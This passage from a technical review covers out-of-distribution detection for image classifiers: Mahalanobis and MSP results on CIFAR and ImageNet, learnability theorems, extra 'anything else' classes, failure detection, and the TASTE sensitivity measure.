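A network trained on CIFAR-10 can represent digits even though that training never rewards it for doing so, especially if it was pre-trained on other images. High scores on SVHN therefore need not contradict Li and colleagues. In Balachandran's tests with a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.9%. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both datasets also scored 99.9%, but it used measurements of how the features respond when parts of the network are switched off, so it was not quite the same test as Li's probe.

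A large change in appearance can affect many features at once, so the detector does not need to single out the ones that matter. In the example above, if unknown images averaged 3 on ten features instead of one, distance over all 100 features would give an AUROC above 99%. This would explain why the same method can easily detect house numbers but miss a dog.

For a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on the features with examples of CIFAR-10 detected that dataset with an AUROC of 95.3%. Without such examples, the better of the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached 63.5%. The features therefore contained most of the information needed to tell the datasets apart, but these two detectors made little use of it. Fort and colleagues had reached 96.2% on the same pair with a fine-tuned transformer and the Mahalanobis distance,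 so good detection is possible without examples.

Balachandran describes these results as complementary to Li's argument and identifies a fault that better test design can remove. In a benchmark of scanned documents, the network had trained on the supposedly unknown class. The detector's AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1% after Balachandran removed that class from the training data and retrained the network. A check of 24 standard pairs of image datasets found no such leak, so leakage doesn't explain the poor result on the CIFAR pair. Balachandran had also claimed that the gap between readers and detectors grows as unknown data get closer to the known data, but retracted this. The measure of closeness was itself a detection score, and the correlation almost vanished with an independent measure.

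### When detection is learnable

A separate line of work asks whether a detector can learn from known data alone, whatever network or score it uses. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a theory of this problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended it to AUROC. One of their measures of error is

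R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where α is the share of unknown images, R_in is the average error on known images, including wrong labels, and R_out is the average error on unknown ones. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible situations if one learning method works in all of them. As the number of known training images grows, its expected error must approach that of the best available rule, although it never sees an unknown image.

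Without restrictions on the unknown data, a classifier cannot learn to reliably flag classes it was never taught. Suppose known values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test values are unknown. If the unknown values lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts every value from 0 to 1, rejects all others, and makes no errors. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, that rule is wrong half the time, while a rule that also rejects values above 0.9 is wrong only 5% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help the classifier choose between the rules.

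Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when known and unknown data never overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks, they prove that detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a learner could satisfy the theorem by memorising every possible known image, which is no help in practice. Their theory is more encouraging for images that differ clearly from the known ones in both class and style, as house numbers do from CIFAR-10. They conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

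Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop the requirement that one sample size be enough for every situation. Even then, detection is not always learnable when known and unknown data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It becomes learnable if the two are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts a point as known only if no situation consistent with the training data could make it unknown. With this separation, that means accepting everything within τ of a training example, much like a nearest-neighbour detector.

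A theorem about separated data applies only if the data are separated in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats may be well separated as images, but Li's three-class network gave them overlapping features, so the theorem offers no assurance for such a network. The number of examples needed to cover the known data with small neighbourhoods can also grow exponentially with the number of features.

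### Keeping the detectors as warnings

A detector can be useful without a guarantee, since catching some new objects may be better than catching none. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that worst-case theorems do not assume. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a position paper, proposes using detectors to check a network in operation instead of judging them by how well they recognise new classes.

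Judging by Li's own measurements, such a warning would catch about a third of unknown images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of unknown ones across 14 ImageNet models and three test sets. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of unknown images accepted fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model, so Li and colleagues agree that extensive pre-training helps.

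Such a detector would be dangerous in a car if engineers took the absence of a warning to mean that every object was familiar. Li's argument is strongest against this use, because a new object that shares the features of a known one triggers no alarm, however carefully engineers choose the threshold.

### Adding an "anything else" class

The most direct remedy is to give the classifier another possible answer and train it with examples. With equal numbers of known images and outliers, the ideal probability that an image x is known is

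p(x | known) / (p(x | known) + p(x | outliers)).

This is close to what Li and colleagues want, because it compares two possible origins of the image. But the formula uses only the outliers collected for training. A future unknown image may be unlikely under both distributions, in which case the formula is little help in identifying the image's origin.

One experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class for "anything else", which it learned from pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The test images came from the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The model assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but it did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

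The experiment is a harsh test because two classes can hardly represent everything else. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, training on ten classes of outliers was enough to help with other kinds of image, although that method lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers instead of adding a class for them. Li and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar the classes were, based on their names. "Mouse" may have scored as similar to "keyboard" because a mouse is also a computer device, although CIFAR-100's pictures show the animal.

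An extra class could work very well for a factory camera that keeps photographing the same few kinds of packaging. Fort and colleagues found that even one example per unknown class helped a pre-trained network considerably. Li objects that many systems, such as self-driving cars, face a different unexpected input each time.

### Detecting wrong answers instead

Another response is to judge an image by whether the classifier will label it correctly, rather than by where it came from. Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao proposed this in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*. Their detector should accept an image if the predicted label matches the true one, and reject it otherwise. It should therefore reject every image of a new class, as well as images of known classes that the classifier mislabels. It may need to accept a painting of a dog with one classifier and reject the same painting with another.

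Li and colleagues likewise urge researchers to decide whether a system should flag altered images or classify them despite the changes. The table shows why the choice matters, using ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes and an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

| Classifier | Renditions labelled correctly | Renditions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
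| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP with a large Vision Transformer | 87.7% | 96.1% |

A test that counts every rendition as out-of-distribution would rank the ResNet-50 best, because MSP rejects more images with it than with any other model. But MSP accepts 71.6% of the renditions, and the ResNet-50 labels only 36.2% of all renditions correctly, so at least 35.4% are accepted with a wrong label. The large transformer mislabels only 12.3% of the renditions, so no more than that can be accepted with a wrong label.

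Averly and Chao compared five scores on ImageNet classifiers. MSP was generally the best at separating right from wrong answers on ordinary images and on altered images of known classes. This fits Li's analysis, since uncertainty about the label is a sensible way to predict labelling errors. No score was consistently best on new classes. The errors of more accurate classifiers were usually easier to detect, but training a ResNet-50 with a newer recipe made it more accurate and its errors harder to detect.

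*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) also recommends judging safety monitors by whether they discard wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, call this aim failure detection. It matches what many users need, but it gives the detector no new information. If a network confidently labels a dog as a truck, MSP misses the error whether the goal is to detect unknown classes or wrong predictions.

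### Measuring changes that affect the task

In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert combine a model of the training data with the classifier's sensitivity to its input. They take one output f, usually the probability of the predicted class, and compute

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here p is the density of the training images, ∇f shows how the output changes with each pixel, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. Under suitable conditions, r averages zero over the training distribution. Kozyra and Reinert approximate ∇log p with a diffusion model and subtract the average of r on training data to correct for approximation errors.

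For example, if two inputs have a standard normal distribution and the output is f = x₁ − x₂, the formula reduces to r = −(x₁ − x₂). Shifting all the data by (1, −1) changes the average of r from 0 to −2. Shifting it by (1, 1) leaves the average at 0, because the output doesn't change. The average density score is the same after either shift, because both move the data equally far from the centre. Kozyra and Reinert found the same pattern when they shifted data in different directions. Their measure followed the prediction error closely, while a density score stayed nearly constant.

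On altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report results competitive with established detectors, though the gains depend on the kind of shift. The method is better suited to checking whether a new camera will disturb a classifier's answers than to detecting new classes, where an unchanged answer can be the problem. If a network labels a dog as a truck with almost complete certainty, small changes to the pixels hardly affect that probability. Both terms of r would then tend to be close to zero, even though the label is wrong.
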